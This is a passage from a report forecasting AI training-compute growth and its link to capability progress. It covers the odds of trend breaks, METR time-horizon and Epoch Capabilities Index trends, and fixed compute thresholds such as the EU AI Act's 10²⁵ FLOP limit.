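| 2% | 10% | 3,125-fold | 3,125-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 5% | 23% | 200-fold | 3,125-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 15% | 56% | 32-fold | 1,250-fold | 570-fold |
| 30% | 83% | 32-fold | 80-fold | 190-fold |

If the chance of a break is 2% a year, close to the historical base rate, including it in the forecast changes neither the median nor the 10th percentile. At 5%, the median stays the same, but the 10th percentile falls to less than a tenth of its former value. The median starts to fall once the yearly chance exceeds about 13%, because a break within five years is then more likely than not. A forecaster who reports only the median can therefore hide a serious risk of a much smaller run.

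The forecast also depends on when a break is most likely. If the yearly chance of a break rises from 5% to 10%, 25%, 35% and then 40%, the total chance within five years is 75%, and the median forecast is 500-fold growth. A constant yearly chance with the same total would give only 200-fold growth, because more of the breaks would come early. For training compute, a rising chance is more realistic, since known construction plans could sustain fast growth into 2028.

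This example leaves out uncertainty about the growth rates and the possibility of an acceleration. Epoch AI included uncertainty about both growth rates in its 2022 simulation of a gradual return to Moore's law. Its median for the largest run of 2030 was about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. The median was about 90 times the lower end, while the upper end was only six times the median. The simpler example has a similar asymmetry. Grok 4's training run had already reached the lower end in 2025.

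### Would slower compute growth slow AI progress?

If AI has improved quickly because compute grew unusually fast, slower growth in compute should mean slower progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used this argument to make a quantitative forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by the time horizon, a metric introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

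They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and further improvements may become harder to find. Under these assumptions, when experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growth proportional to it. If a developer also keeps the split between training and experiments constant, the two effects combine into one equation:

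$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \eta\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log R}{dt}$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon and *R* is total compute for research and training. The parameter *η* measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *λ*/*β* is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the time horizon.

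Whitfill and colleagues estimate *η* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. Together, these estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute makes the time horizon about 7.7 times as long. If growth in compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months instead of every six.

The paper tested the response to compute on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a log-log chart, a shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the returns seemed to diminish slightly at the top. The paper does not treat the evidence as decisive.

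One forecast, based on OpenAI's spending projections, has compute growth slowing from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. It would be longer still if returns to compute diminish.

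This argument also implies that large advances are most likely before the slowdown. Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute a major new capability needs, so each further tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough. The chance of reaching that capability in a given year is then proportional to the number of tenfold increases that year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this increases effective compute by 1.24 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth fell to twofold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the increase would be 0.54 orders of magnitude a year. Growth that took four years at the old rate would then take more than nine, or about six if algorithmic progress did not slow.

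The inference concerns the chance per year, so several decades of slow growth could still account for more of the total chance than four fast years. The inference also assumes that the capability depends on scale and not on, say, a new kind of training method that could be discovered at any time.

#### Could better algorithms or automated research make up the difference?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat. It also predicts that developers will respond by investing more in better algorithms, offsetting part of the slowdown.

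How much they could offset depends on whether research is limited mainly by compute or by people. Whitfill and colleagues included research staff, whose number has grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, in an alternative version of their model. In that version, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly and compute still affects the result directly and through experiments.

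AI systems could increase research labour much faster than hiring can. In the version with staff, effective research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to make up for a fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year. Human researchers alone can't achieve that, but AI agents might if they could do the researchers' work. Whitfill's team assumes in its main model that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI research speeds itself up without more compute, so the forecast is not evidence against such an acceleration.

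The evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is weak. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the rate of AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, and the gain persisted as compute growth slowed, it would offset a halving of progress from that slowdown. But AI agents also need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so they could contribute less when compute becomes scarce.

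### What the acceleration of 2024 shows about the link

Capabilities have already accelerated without a known acceleration in training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It estimates that training compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year over the same period.

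METR's series also accelerated, although estimates of the acceleration vary. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the roughly 200 days for the whole series since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

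Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the past doubling time of 218 days continued, o1's successors would take 4.8 years to reach a horizon of one working month. With an 89-day doubling time, they would take about two years.

The faster rate has matched later models better. Extended from o1's release in December 2024 to April 2026, the 218-day trend implies a horizon of about 3 hours and the 89-day trend about 28 hours. Globaia puts the longest measured horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours, much closer to the faster forecast, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length.

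METR's first report of a possible acceleration depended on only six data points. The January update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In March 2026, a correction to the statistical model lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction amounts to about one month of progress, so the correction does not explain the acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures with a method similar to the one Pesaran and Timmermann recommend for choosing a window. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past data, measured how well each would have predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the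 line for other models.

The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. AI progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. The measures also cover similar skills and could share the same distortions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ECI scale has no natural unit, so "90% faster" depends partly on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks.

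The acceleration is a problem for Whitfill's model, which treats the growth of the time horizon since 2019 as constant. Counting research compute as well as the largest runs doesn't obviously solve this. OpenAI's research and training compute grew an estimated 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, less than the fivefold trend for the largest runs. This estimate covers one company in one year, but it doesn't suggest that growth in the model's input has sped up.

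The shift towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning is a better explanation, because both could improve results without changing the trend in total training compute much.

If this explanation is correct, the acceleration could end once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of each run. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The ECI shows no such slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the best ECI score as rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

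A forecaster should still expect slower compute growth to slow progress, other things being equal, but should not assume that the two will always change in proportion. A change in training methods roughly doubled measured progress within two years, and a similar change could hide the effect of a compute slowdown for a while. But if the gains from reinforcement learning ran out at the same time as budgets, progress would slow by more than the compute trend implies.

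### Fixed compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, only the very largest models exceeded it. A training run that is on trend in December 2026 would use 500 times that amount.

A threshold ten times higher delays the problem by only about 17 months at fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI projected the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, starting with Grok 3 in February 2025:

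| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop increasing their investment. The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still rises about sixfold in three years, because developers keep training new ones. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore give regulators more time, but would not keep the number of regulated models small.

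These projections include only notable models and count each original training run once, so a law that treats every released version separately could cover far more models. Outsiders cannot yet check the projection for 2027 because they lack compute estimates for the newest models.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. On the assumptions described earlier, GPT-5 used at most 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 probably used more than 10²⁶, although it was older and generally less capable. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a threshold that once identified the most capable models can end up covering too many models while still missing some of the risks it is meant to catch.

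Raising the threshold by a fixed factor every year would write the current trend into law. Suppose that a legislature sets it at a tenth of the largest run and raises it fivefold annually. If growth in the largest run falls to twofold a year at the start of the third year, the largest run after five years will be 200 times its original size, but the threshold will be 312.5 times that original size, so no model will reach it. If the chance of such a slowdown is 15% each year, there is a 39% chance that it comes early enough for this to happen. Regulators could avoid this risk by regularly reviewing the threshold and adjusting it to the runs that developers confidentially report.
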